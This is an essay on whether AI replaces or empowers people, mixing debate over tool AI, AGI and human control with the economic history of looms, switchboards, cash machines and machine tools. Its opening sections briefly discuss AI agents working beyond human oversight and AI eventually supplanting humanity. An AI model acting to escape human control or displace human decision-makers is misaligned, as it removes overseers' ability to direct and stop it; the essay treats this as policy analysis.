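# Tool or second species: whether AI replaces people or empowers them, and whether that is a design choice

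## What "tool", "replacement" and "second species" mean

People who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it will replace humans or make them more capable, and about whether anyone can choose between the two. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, thinks governments can. In 2025 he wrote that humanity could keep AI as a tool that makes people more capable, rather than let it become "a new species that replaces and eventually supplants us". Some critics reply that competition between companies and between countries leaves nobody free to make this choice. Others doubt that there is a clear line between a tool and a replacement.

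"New species", or "second species", is a figure of speech for AI systems that pursue their own goals, match or exceed people across most abilities, and could take over humanity's position. No existing system fits that description in full, but companies already sell AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. By December 2026 an agent could fill in forms, do research online, install and test software, and help solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for one such model. OpenAI's own researchers hand agents much of their work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, without human intervention, the agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four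 to eight.

Agents do worse where success is hard to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong tried six models on everyday tasks of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

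### Three things called replacement

The word "replacement" covers at least three events. Displacement from work means that machines take over tasks people did for pay. Displacement from decisions means that machines take over choices people used to make, whether or not anyone loses a job. Succession means that AI takes humanity's place as the dominant kind of being. In Aguirre's account, each leads to the next, as AI becomes a cheaper alternative to people first in the economy and then in thinking and deciding, and ends up in control of civilisation. That may be right, but each step needs its own argument, because any of the three can happen without the others.

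Aristotle imagined tools that would take over people's work but leave the decisions to a person. In a passage of the *Politics* that *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas, 2024) discusses at length, he supposes that if shuttles could weave and plectra could play lyres by themselves, master-craftsmen would not need assistants. The assistants' work would disappear, but the master would still decide what to weave. In a similar case from 2026, the AI company Anthropic describes its model Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken software pipeline and then, as The Rundown AI reports, asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer no longer does the repair but still makes the decision.

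Professional tennis is the reverse case. Major tournaments use cameras and software to judge whether a ball landed in or out, and the computer scientist Gerhard Fischer points out in *A Research Framework Focused on AI and Humans* that neither the players nor the referee can challenge the result. The line judges lost both their work and the decisions they used to make. The referee still works at the match and has lost only the power to overrule a call.

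Succession without the other two is harder to picture, and the only examples are imaginary. AI systems might spread across planets where nobody had ever held a job or governed anything, and come to outnumber and outmatch humanity while life on Earth went on as before. People would then no longer be the dominant kind of being, though they would have lost no tasks or choices to machines. On Earth, succession would almost certainly mean that AI also took over the large political decisions, so the separation in this case is mostly logical.

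The distinction between losing jobs and losing control still matters for evidence. We can learn little about who makes decisions from a count of lost jobs, since a firm may have kept all its staff but handed its pricing and hiring decisions to software. For the same reason, a law that protected every job would not by itself keep people in control of such decisions.

### Automation and augmentation

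Automation means a machine does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means a machine makes a person better at a task they still do. Fischer describes the two as a substituting force and a complementing force, both present throughout history. Fischer treats the balance between them as a matter of design.

Much depends on what one counts as the task. A spelling corrector automates the checking of spelling and augments the writing of letters. Driving a school bus looks like one task until someone proposes to automate it. Ober and Tasioulas quote the policy writer Oren Cass, who noticed that a well-known study had listed the job as one that computers could take over, and who asked what parents would think of locking twenty children in a self-driving vehicle with no adult. The driver steers the bus and also supervises the children, and a machine that steers has automated half of the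 job. A McKinsey estimate from 2018, which the same authors cite, shows how far the two ways of counting can diverge: machines could take over just under 5% of occupations entirely, but around 30% of the tasks in 60% of occupations. The figures predate current AI and are surely too low now. The gap between tasks and jobs remains. (Economists add a further category, new tasks, for work requiring human expertise that did not exist until a technology created the need for it.)

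Automation is also not always a loss to the person whose task it removes. Fischer's example of automation acting as a servant is robots that search for hidden bombs, which few people want to do by hand. At the other extreme, automation leaves people pushing buttons and takes the meaning and satisfaction out of their work. Ober and Tasioulas draw a similar line, and add that a state could not fully compensate displaced workers by paying them an income, because work also provides achievement, friendship with colleagues and self-esteem. If they are right, "what happened to people" has to include more than wages.

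### What counts as a tool

People who want AI to be a tool mean different things by the word. Ober and Tasioulas mean an instrument with no aims of its own. People first decide which ends are worth pursuing and which means are acceptable, and only then use the "intelligent tool". They grant that AI systems are autonomous in a minimal sense, since the systems run without guidance beyond a certain point and produce results that their designers do not fully control or predict. But in their view, the systems cannot stand back from a goal and ask whether it is worth pursuing.

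*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan 2025), published by the Oxford Internet Institute, disputes the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Much of the dispute is about what "agent" means. Harari calls AI an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan reserves the term for beings that act with forethought and intention, regulate their own conduct and reflect on it. The software that companies sell as "agents" plainly meets Harari's definition, but that doesn't mean it meets Margaryan's.

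Ober and Tasioulas argue that nobody could rightly use a machine as a tool if its capacity for reasoning were comparable to a person's, even if people kept the power to do so. They do not rule out such machines in the future. Advocates of tools seldom mention this condition. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some human beings were merely intelligent instruments, and building a reasoning being for use would repeat his mistake. On Ober and Tasioulas's account, engineers cannot keep raising a system's abilities indefinitely and still call it a tool. They conclude that people should not try to build a machine with human or superhuman reason.

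Other writers define the difference by who decides. In the 1970s the social critic Ivan Illich asked whether the user controls the tool or the tool, and through it the tool's maker, controls the user, as Josh Brake explains in *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI*. In this sense, a tool is a system whose user keeps the decisions, but it is hard to say which decisions, and how firmly. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese said she expected people to delegate more complex work and direct it "at a much higher level" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Users would then make fewer but larger decisions. According to The Rundown AI, the average OpenAI researcher in October 2026 had agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, which is more than anyone can follow step by step. Approving work without being able to follow it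 does not meet the stricter standard of meaningful human control, which requires people to have the practical ability, as well as the authority, to understand, direct, override and stop a system.

Aguirre instead defines "Tool AI" by the system's properties, as AI that does not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person choosing or approving its steps, which is distinct from how capable it is. A thermostat acts on its own but can do almost nothing, while a chess program can beat every living player but does nothing until somebody starts a game. Generality is the range of things one system can do. Aguirre would allow a system to be very strong on some of these properties, as long as it does not combine all three.

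Aguirre calls the full combination artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, while superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of it, but definitions of AGI differ on whether the system must act autonomously. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Franzen reports that the company said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Fischer defines AGI by the ability to understand and learn any intellectual task that a human being can, and does not mention autonomy. A system that could do everything but waited for approval at each step might be AGI by Fischer's definition, but would not be by OpenAI's or Aguirre's.

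A single general system is also different from a general-purpose technology, which is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity, the standard example, reached nearly every industry through motors, lamps and heaters that each did one narrow thing, so a technology can spread across the economy without any one device being general. Aguirre's hope for tool AI relies on AI being able to spread in a similar way.

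A system can be a tool in one of the three senses but not in another. The tennis system has no aims and does one thing, so Ober and Tasioulas could call it a tool, and so could Aguirre, but the official on court has no say over its verdicts. An engineer kept the final decision when the Claude agent repaired the pipeline, but the underlying model is general, highly capable and able to work alone for long stretches, which is close to the combination that Aguirre wants companies not to build. An instruction to "build tools" therefore gives little guidance until somebody says which kind. Of the three kinds, only a tool whose user keeps the decisions directly rules out displacement from decisions. This kind is also the hardest to check from outside, because it depends on how people use a system as well as on how engineers made it.

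### The objection that no tool is neutral

Some critics of technology would drop the word "tool" altogether. In *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026), Michael Sacasas argues that AI is an environment. A person can pick up a tool and put it down, whereas an environment changes the people inside it, however carefully they behave. Sacasas draws on Illich, who argued in his later work that the age of tools had given way to an age of systems, and that nobody can stand outside a system to direct it.

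He also quotes the philosopher Antón Barba-Kay on Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical about AI. Leo argued that technology is not neutral, because it takes on the traits of the people who design, fund, govern and use it. Barba-Kay answers that when people call technology neutral, they mean exactly that everything depends on whose hands it is in. For Barba-Kay, the deeper point is that "tool" suggests a limited set of targeted uses, while AI has as many uses as language and changes the conditions under which people think and choose.

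Sacasas offers thin evidence for his strongest claim. It is largely testimony, which he himself calls anecdotal. For example, a reader at a company of 600,000 people reports that the teams using AI most carefully are losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. His argument is also in tension with the remedy he recommends, training one's perception, which can only help if people can notice what the environment is doing to them and resist some of it.

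A weaker version of the objection seems hard to deny. Fischer, who favours tools, worries that people who rely on calculators, spelling correctors and navigation systems may lose their arithmetic, spelling and geography. This is most a problem for the idea of a tool as a system whose user keeps the decisions. After years of taking advice, people can still have the formal right to decide but have lost the judgement that made the right worth having. Augmentation can therefore end up displacing people from decisions without anyone having chosen that. But this does not make the choice of design pointless, because which tools people get matters more if the tools change them.

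### Three questions for earlier technologies

Looms, machine tools and telephone exchanges also took over human tasks, and their history is a way to test the claim that designers or governments choose between replacing people and empowering them. For each technology, the questions are whether two workable designs were available, whether the choice between them changed what happened to people, and whether the choice lasted once competitors could choose otherwise.

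Fischer contrasts a car that drives itself with one that supports a human driver. These are two designs for the same journey. Each is workable only if it does the job at a price and a level of safety that buyers would accept, so a sketch or a prototype is not enough. If only one design ever worked, the engineers had no choice to make.

Two different designs may still lead to the same outcome. A taxi driver whose car does most of the steering keeps a job, though perhaps with lower pay and less say over the route, and a fall in demand for taxis could end the job under either design. Comparing designs therefore means looking at employment, pay, skill and who makes the decisions, and asking whether any difference was caused by the design or by the law, the owners or the customers.

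Optimism about design most often meets resistance on the last question. Technological determinism is the view that physical constraints and economic incentives, not deliberate choice, determine which technologies are built. A determinist can accept that a taxi company might buy cars designed to keep a driver, but predicts that a rival without drivers will undercut the company, which must then follow or close. A design that kept people in place and survived open competition would count against this prediction. If it survived only while a law, a union or a monopoly held rivals back, then choice was still possible, but the engineers could not have sustained it alone.

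## Looms, electric motors, switchboards and cash machines, 1760–2020

### Spinning and weaving

British cotton spinners of the 1770s could choose between two kinds of machine. The spinning jenny fitted in a cottage and let one person spin many threads at once by hand. The water-frame needed a mill, a waterwheel and attendants with little skill. The historian Sydney Chapman wrote in 1904 that the jenny only multiplied the spinner's hands, whereas the water-frame replaced the spinner's skill. His distinction is close to the modern one between augmentation and automation. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) quotes Chapman alongside a complaint that cotton spinners made to Parliament around 1780, which said that the jennies were in the hands of the poor and the patent machines were mostly in the hands of the rich.

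Cottage and factory machines were both workable designs for spinning for perhaps twenty years, until factory yarn undercut cottage yarn on price. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s. Samuel Crompton's mule cut that to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules needed only 300 by about 1795.

Historians disagree about how much the hand spinners suffered. Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise that cheap yarn created a boom in handloom weaving, which employed many former spinners, and that protests against spinning machines died out after riots in 1779. In *Stranded spinsters*, Humphries and Schneider (2018) call the destruction of hand spinning an earlier and more significant case of technological unemployment than the better-known case of the weavers. Both accounts may be right for different places, since a woman spinning wool in a county with no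 cotton trade could not move from the wheel to the loom as a Lancashire family could.

In the boom years of 1780 to 1800, a handloom weaver may have earned as much as 40 shillings (480 pence) for a four-day week. The figures below are from Acemoglu and Johnson, who take the pay figures from a series the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910.

| | Handloom weavers | Weekly pay | Power looms in Britain |
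|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | very few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 200,000–250,000 | 75 pence (1830) | at least 100,000 (1833) |

Using the economic historian Robert Allen's price index, Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' real earnings fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, to about a quarter of their peak. A parliamentary committee of 1835 measured the same fall by how much food a week's pay bought. Averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, it bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

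Crowding in the trade must explain a good part of the early fall in handloom weavers' pay. Handweaving was easy to learn and cheap to enter, and the number of handloom weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a summary of this research, attributes the fall simply to the spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820. But if the figure of 40 shillings is right, pay had already halved by 1806, when almost nobody in Britain wove cotton by power. Even in 1820, factories had only about 11,000 weavers. The power loom probably mattered most from the 1820s, when it kept pay from recovering and then pushed it lower.

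For a while, manufacturers could choose between handlooms and power looms. In the first decade of the nineteenth century a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom, and inventors were still improving both. The "dandy loom", a handloom, wound on the finished cloth automatically, so the weaver could work without stopping. By the mid-1820s a power loom worked up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and one boy minding two power looms could do up to fifteen times the work of a cottage weaver. Tens of thousands of people kept working at handlooms anyway, for what the historian Eric Hobsbawm called starvation wages.

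Part of their reason was that the factory took decisions away from them. Handloom weavers chose when and how hard to work, and many sold their cloth rather than their labour. Factory owners set the hours, preferred women and children because they were cheaper and easier to control, and informally agreed not to hire anyone who had quit a nearby mill. There were also few factory jobs to move to before the 1820s.

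Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the falling demand for labour and the harsh factory system "were choices". Their evidence is much better for the factory system than for the power loom. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the law barred workers from bargaining collectively but did not act against understandings among employers. After about 1850, with wider voting rights and stronger unions, factories no longer imposed the same hours or employed very young children, so power weaving cannot have technically required the earlier conditions. But Acemoglu and Johnson do not describe a rival loom that would have kept the weavers' skills in use and matched the power loom on cost. On their evidence, prices ended handweaving, and the law and the owners' power made factory work as bad as it was.

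### Why factory weaving jobs grew

Later weavers did better. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that power looms and their successors automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weavers grew. Cloth became so much cheaper that people bought far more of it.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, expresses this as a simple model. Let *A* be the amount of cloth a worker makes in an hour and *w* the hourly wage. In a competitive market the price of cloth is *p* = *w*/*A*, and the industry needs *L* = *D*(*p*)/*A* hours of labour, where *D*(*p*) is the amount of cloth people buy at that price. If wages stay constant, a 1% rise in productivity changes employment by about (*ε* − 1)%, where *ε* is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Employment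 therefore grows by about 1% if *ε* is 2, and shrinks by about 0.5% if *ε* is 0.5.

Bessen argues that textile jobs rose and then fell because *ε* declines as a product gets cheaper. When most people own one set of clothes, they buy much more cloth if the price falls, but once they have full wardrobes and curtains, they buy only a little more. American output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies roughly three times as much labour. In the twentieth century productivity kept rising but demand did not keep up. US makers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for some of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s, though Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing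 demand.

If this is right, the same sort of automation can create jobs in one century and destroy them in another, even if designers' intentions don't change. But the model assumes that technology makes each worker more productive, and leaves out machines that need no worker at all. It also counts jobs within one industry, so a handloom weaver's ruin and a mill girl's new wage offset each other.

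Wages took longer to respond than employment did. Acemoglu and Johnson find that British cotton factory workers' real wages rose little between about 1820 and 1850, which they explain by the workers' lack of bargaining power and the shortage of new kinds of work for them. Bessen thinks factory pay stagnated until technical skills and training became standardised, and then rose sharply. *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen, 2012) attributes much of the growth in weaving output per hour to better workers, who learned to mind more looms with less attention to each. This is evidence against the view that the power loom simply removed skill from weaving, because although it removed the handloom weavers' skill, the factories depended on a different one within a generation or two.

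### The old laws and the Luddites

English law had restricted textile machinery for centuries. In the early 1550s Parliament banned gig mills, machines that raised the surface of woollen cloth and did part of the work of skilled finishers. An Act of 1555 limited the number of looms a country clothier could own, and the Statute of Artificers of 1563 required a seven-year apprenticeship for many trades. Enforcement was patchy, and cotton mostly escaped these rules because it was a newer industry. When woollen workers petitioned Parliament in the early 1800s to enforce the old laws, it suspended them from 1803 and repealed most of them in 1809. It repealed the apprenticeship requirement in 1814. The House of Commons also rejected a bill for a minimum wage in cotton weaving in 1808.

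*Death to machines?* (Skidelsky, 2014) describes the Luddites as textile workers, mainly weavers, who smashed machinery and burned factories because the machines were robbing them of wages and jobs. They took their name from Ned Ludd, supposedly an apprentice who broke two knitting frames in 1779. The Nottinghamshire stocking makers who started the movement in 1811 objected more narrowly to employers who used wide frames to make cheap stockings cut from a single sheet of fabric, and who hired people without an apprenticeship. The stocking makers worked on knitting frames themselves, and the machine was more than two hundred years old. In Yorkshire, Luddites attacked gig mills and shearing frames, which did replace cloth finishers, and in Lancashire crowds attacked mills with power looms.

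Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York.

The Yorkshire cloth finishers are probably the best example from this period of a choice between two ways of doing the same job. Mills could finish cloth by hand or by machine, and the choice mattered a good deal to the finishers. Handwork survived in parts of Yorkshire with help from an old law and a credible threat of violence. It did not last long after Parliament repealed the law and the army suppressed the threat, because other mills were already finishing cloth more cheaply by machine. The finishers had no way to make handwork competitive and never claimed that they did.

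### Electric motors

Nineteenth-century factories ran on a single steam engine or waterwheel, which turned a long overhead shaft connected to each machine by leather belts. When electricity arrived in the 1880s, most factory owners who adopted it either replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, or divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor. The alternative was "unit drive", with a separate motor on every machine.

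*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, examines the delay. Around 1900, some twenty years after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s. In David's account, owners had little reason to scrap buildings and steam engines that still worked, and electricity from central stations remained expensive for years. Giving each machine its own motor also brought its full benefits only in a new kind of factory. Without overhead shafts, a building could have one storey and a lighter roof, with machines arranged in the order the work required. Architects and engineers had to learn to design such factories, and companies had to be ready to build them.

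So factories had two workable designs for about forty years. Neither was meant to spare or replace workers. The people who chose between them were thinking of fuel, floor space and output, and the consequences for workers were mostly a by-product. Unit drive removed dangerous belts and let in more light. It also let one worker stop a machine without stopping the rest. But the freedom to put machines anywhere was equally useful to Henry Ford, whose moving assembly line of 1913 set the pace for everyone on it. So many workers quit that year that Ford had to hire several times over for each position, and in January 1914 the company roughly doubled basic pay to five dollars a day. Electrical engineering permitted both the worker's switch and the manager's conveyor. (Managers and unions later fought over a similar question with numerically controlled machine tools.)

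Later studies find that some factory workers gained and others lost. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, in *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (1998), found that American industries which relied more on purchased electricity paid their blue-collar workers substantially more between 1909 and 1929, and employed better-educated ones by 1940. Rowena Gray, in *Taking Technology to Task* (2013), found that electrification raised the demand for clerical, numerical, planning and people skills relative to manual ones. It also lowered the relative demand for jobs that relied on dexterity, which were in the middle of the skill range.

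The two studies show what happened to people as electricity spread, but neither compares workers under unit drive with workers under group drive, so they don't show that the choice of layout made the difference. Unit drive lasted without the support of a law or union because it was also the cheaper way to produce.

### Telephone switchboards

Early telephone calls went through an operator, who joined two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By 1920 operators were about 2% of all working women in the United States, and 4% of young, white, American-born working women, the group the telephone company AT&T mostly recruited from. Mechanical switching replaced the operators. Customers turned a dial on their own telephones, and each turn sent pulses that set switches at the exchange until the two lines connected.

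Mechanical telephone switches had existed since the 1880s, but AT&T took almost a century to adopt them everywhere. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) explains that the company could not mechanise operators' work in isolation because nearly everything else in its business depended on how they handled calls. AT&T tried automatic equipment in 1902, after small independent companies had begun using it, and found that it compared poorly with operators on cost and performance. Mechanical switching became more attractive as the network grew. Each new subscriber added a possible connection to every existing one, so in big cities the work of connecting calls grew much faster than the number of telephones. In 1917 AT&T's engineers began to recommend mechanical switching for large cities and operators for small ones. The share of the company's telephones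 with dials reached 32% by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last exchange switched in 1978.

AT&T also tried an intermediate system at two exchanges in Newark, New Jersey, in 1915. Customers still spoke to an operator, who keyed the number into automatic equipment that made the connection. The equipment was a tool for operators in the ordinary sense, and it worked. The company moved on to dials, which let customers enter the number themselves, so it didn't have to pay an operator to do it.

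Cities switched to dial telephones at different times, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the local job market. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, use this variation to estimate the effects on two groups of women. They compare 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not, and they follow about 27,000 individual operators from one census to the next. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross traced the operators through family trees that users had built on a genealogy website. They matched most of the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

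Women who were already operators lost out. Ten years later, those in cities that had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those elsewhere, a drop of roughly a third. Only a few found other jobs in the telephone industry. Operators aged 26 and over did worst, and were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Those who did find work were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. A government survey from the time traced 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33, many of them after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay. The averages may understate the harm to women who wanted a career, because annual turnover was as high as 40% and many operators would have left within a few years anyway.

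Among young women who came of age after the switch, the number working as operators dropped at once by 50% to 80%, but their overall employment rate did not fall. They became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead. Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that dial telephones created these jobs by making the local economy more productive. Much of the secretarial growth was in industries that had rarely employed secretaries, and Feigenbaum and Gross's best explanation is that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. It also came when demand for office work was rising nationwide. The comparison between cities accounts for that trend, but a similar shock in a decade when demand was not rising might have ended worse.

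The occupation lasted for decades after the first dial telephones. The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, because the network was growing faster than AT&T could mechanise it. Long-distance and emergency calls still needed an operator, usually an older and more experienced one. The blog Conversable Economist puts the number of switchboard operators of all kinds at 350,000 in 1950, after which the job disappeared.

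AT&T's history shows that a company may replace workers even when no competitor forces it to. AT&T was usually the only telephone company in a large city, so it could have kept its operators without losing customers to a cheaper rival, and for a long time it did. It automated because its own costs were climbing. Its monopoly allowed managers to take their time, which is presumably why Lowell's operators were replaced about fourteen years later than Lawrence's. No law decided the outcome, although regulators had to approve each change. AT&T could have made a separate decision about employment and reduced the harm to existing operators by retraining or pensioning them all, even with the same switches.

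### Cash machines

American banks began installing cash machines in 1969 and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over tellers' most common tasks, but the number of tellers rose slightly, from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015).

Bessen gives two reasons. First, cash machines cut the number of tellers the average urban branch needed from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Second, banks wanted the remaining tellers to get to know customers and sell them loans and other products, so the part of the job that machines could not do became more valuable.

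The growth in branches does not fully explain why the number of tellers held up. If staffing falls from 20 to 13 per branch and the number of branches rises by 43%, the total number of tellers falls by about 7%. That is a small loss for such a large change in technology, but other things must have kept the national total from falling. Banks also had reasons besides lower costs to open branches. States had been relaxing their limits on branch banking since the 1970s, and in 1994 Congress allowed banks to open branches across state lines. Banks could then enter new markets with or without cash machines. Some of the jobs that economists attribute to the machine's effect on costs were therefore due to changes in the law.

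The number of bank tellers in the US later fell, from about 600,000 in 2008 to fewer than 400,000 by 2022, according to the government. In March 2026 the writer David Oks argued that the iPhone had reduced teller jobs in a way the cash machine had not, because it made branches less necessary. The cash machine replaced some of the work done inside a branch, but customers still had to go there or somewhere near it. Once they could check a balance, send money and deposit a photographed cheque on a phone, many had no reason to go at all.

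Oks's explanation fits both the timing and what tellers were doing by then, since a relationship with customers is worth little to a bank if the customers stay away. But the financial crisis of 2008 started a long period of bank mergers and very low interest rates, which also gave banks reasons to close branches. Law played a part too, because depositing a cheque by photograph depends on a federal Act of 2003 that made a copy printed from an image legally equivalent to the original.

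Banks could have used cash machines just to cut staff, but many chose to turn tellers into sales staff instead. This changed tellers' daily work and probably preserved some of their jobs for ten or twenty years. But the strategy depended on customers coming into branches, which no bank controlled.

### Horses

The first machines that seemed likely to replace horses also increased demand for them. Railways took over long-distance haulage from the 1830s, but passengers and parcels still had to get to and from the station, so more rail traffic meant more horse-drawn carts and cabs. Gregory Clark notes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in Britain peaked only in 1901, at about 3.25 million. Motor vehicles could also make the short journeys, and by 1924 fewer than two million horses were left. In the United States, tractors, trucks and cars reduced the number of horses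 and mules from more than 25 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million in 1960.

Clark's explanation is that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Nothing in market theory guarantees that human wages will stay above the cost of living, either. David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, after seeing what was happening to the weavers, he wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour.

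The analogy between horses and workers fails in several places. A horse could pull and carry, and when engines did both more cheaply, it could not learn other work. Young women who would have been telephone operators could work as typists instead. Owners also bred fewer horses when they needed fewer, while nobody manages the human population that way. And people, unlike horses, can own things, so someone with savings or a pension can receive part of the profits from the machines.

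People can also vote, strike and bargain. This may be the most important difference in deciding who benefits from machines, but people do not have these powers automatically. Most handloom weavers had no vote and no legal right to bargain, and Parliament refused when they asked for a minimum wage. The difference in skills protects people only as long as there is useful work that they can learn and that machines cannot do more cheaply. The dial telephone could do only one thing, so it left typing, cooking and nearly everything else to people. A machine that could learn new jobs as readily as a young woman could in 1925 would leave people in a position more like the horse's.

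## Numerically controlled machines and union-designed software, 1945–1990

In the late 1940s American engineers developed two ways to automate the same machine tool, one of which depended on a skilled worker. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. Until then a machinist read the drawing, chose the speed and depth of each cut, and turned the handwheels that moved the cutter. In *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984), the historian David Noble reconstructs both designs from patents, archives and the engineers' recollections.

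### Recording a machinist, or writing a program

Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated "record-playback" in 1947. Someone first cut a part by hand or guided a stylus around a template. Sensors on the machine's moving parts turned each motion into an electrical signal, and a magnetic tape stored the signals. When an operator loaded a new piece of metal and played the tape, motors repeated the motions to within a thousandth of an inch. The engineers also planned to erase mistakes from the tapes, cut out the pauses in which a machinist measured the part or checked the drawing, and play slow, careful recordings back at a higher speed.

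In numerical control, a programmer in an office read the drawing and planned every cut without touching the machine, then wrote down the order of operations, the speeds and the coordinates the cutter should pass through. These instructions were punched into paper tape. A control unit read the tape and sent pulses to motors, which moved the machine in tiny steps. If the first part came out wrong, the programmer had to find the error and correct the tape.

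Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a numerically controlled machine in 1952 with money from the US Air Force. Curved surfaces required many coordinates, and in 1955 the engineers told the Air Force that for some jobs the cost of programming by hand cancelled out the savings from the machine. They developed a programming language called APT, which let a computer do the calculations. At first, using APT required professional mathematicians and the largest computers available.

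Noble compares record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance, and numerical control to the Jacquard loom, for which someone translated a drawn pattern into punched cards. (The project inspired Kurt Vonnegut, then a GE publicist, to write his novel *Player Piano*.) Record-playback captures the machinist's judgement about the metal directly on tape, including small adjustments the machinist might not be able to describe, whereas a numerical control programmer has to anticipate them all.

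But GE's engineers also wanted to need less skilled labour. Holmes's boss, Harry Palmer, called record-playback a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", since one good machinist could make the tapes and lower-paid operators could run them. A factory might have needed far fewer machinists under either design. The designs differed more clearly over who would decide how to cut the metal, so this case is a better test of whether technology takes decisions away from workers than of whether it takes away their jobs.

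### Why numerical control won

Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control because it took decisions away from the shop floor. GE had lost a bitter strike at its Schenectady plant in early 1946, and for years afterwards managers and machinists there fought over work pace and pay. Machinists could limit output informally. Bethlehem Steel, a GE customer, complained that the men who ground its steel rolls might finish only eight a day, no matter what. Earl Troup, a GE engineer, later explained that record-playback let the machinist set speeds and output, while numerical control gave that power to management, and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?"

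The other influence in Noble's account is the Air Force, which wanted intricate aircraft parts and standard programs that one factory could send to another in an emergency. The military spent $62 million on development alone, according to lecture notes on Noble's earlier essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*. The government also created a market for the machines before there were willing customers. By the end of 1955, the Air Force had changed $100 million of machine orders to numerical control and bought more than a hundred numerically controlled machines for aircraft companies to try out. An engineer at Giddings and Lewis, a machine-tool builder, recalled that none of those companies had the slightest confidence in the idea at the time.

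Thomas Edwards, who monitored the MIT project for the Air Force, advocated record-playback. He thought that recording motions would be simpler and much cheaper for most machine tools, and in 1951 he asked to work on it full time. His superiors had already invested heavily in MIT's approach, and he eventually left.

Defenders of numerical control reply that record-playback could not cut complex aircraft parts. The Air Force wanted machines that moved along five axes at once, with the cutter travelling in three directions while it tilted in two more, and no machinist could coordinate all five by hand. Noble accepts this limit but says machinists could do more than 90% of metalworking. Recording might also have worked for five-axis machines if the movements came from a template instead of a machinist. Giddings and Lewis won a contract for a five-axis machine to cut aircraft skins for Lockheed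 by proposing to record the movements of a stylus as it followed a template. The companies then switched to tapes that a computer prepared from numbers, so the recorded version never had a proper trial.

Reviewers disagreed sharply about Noble's book, according to the 2011 article *David F. Noble* in Technology and Culture. The labour historian David Brody called its approach dogmatic. Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of technology, admired the research but complained that Noble had disregarded economic explanations in favour of social and political ones.

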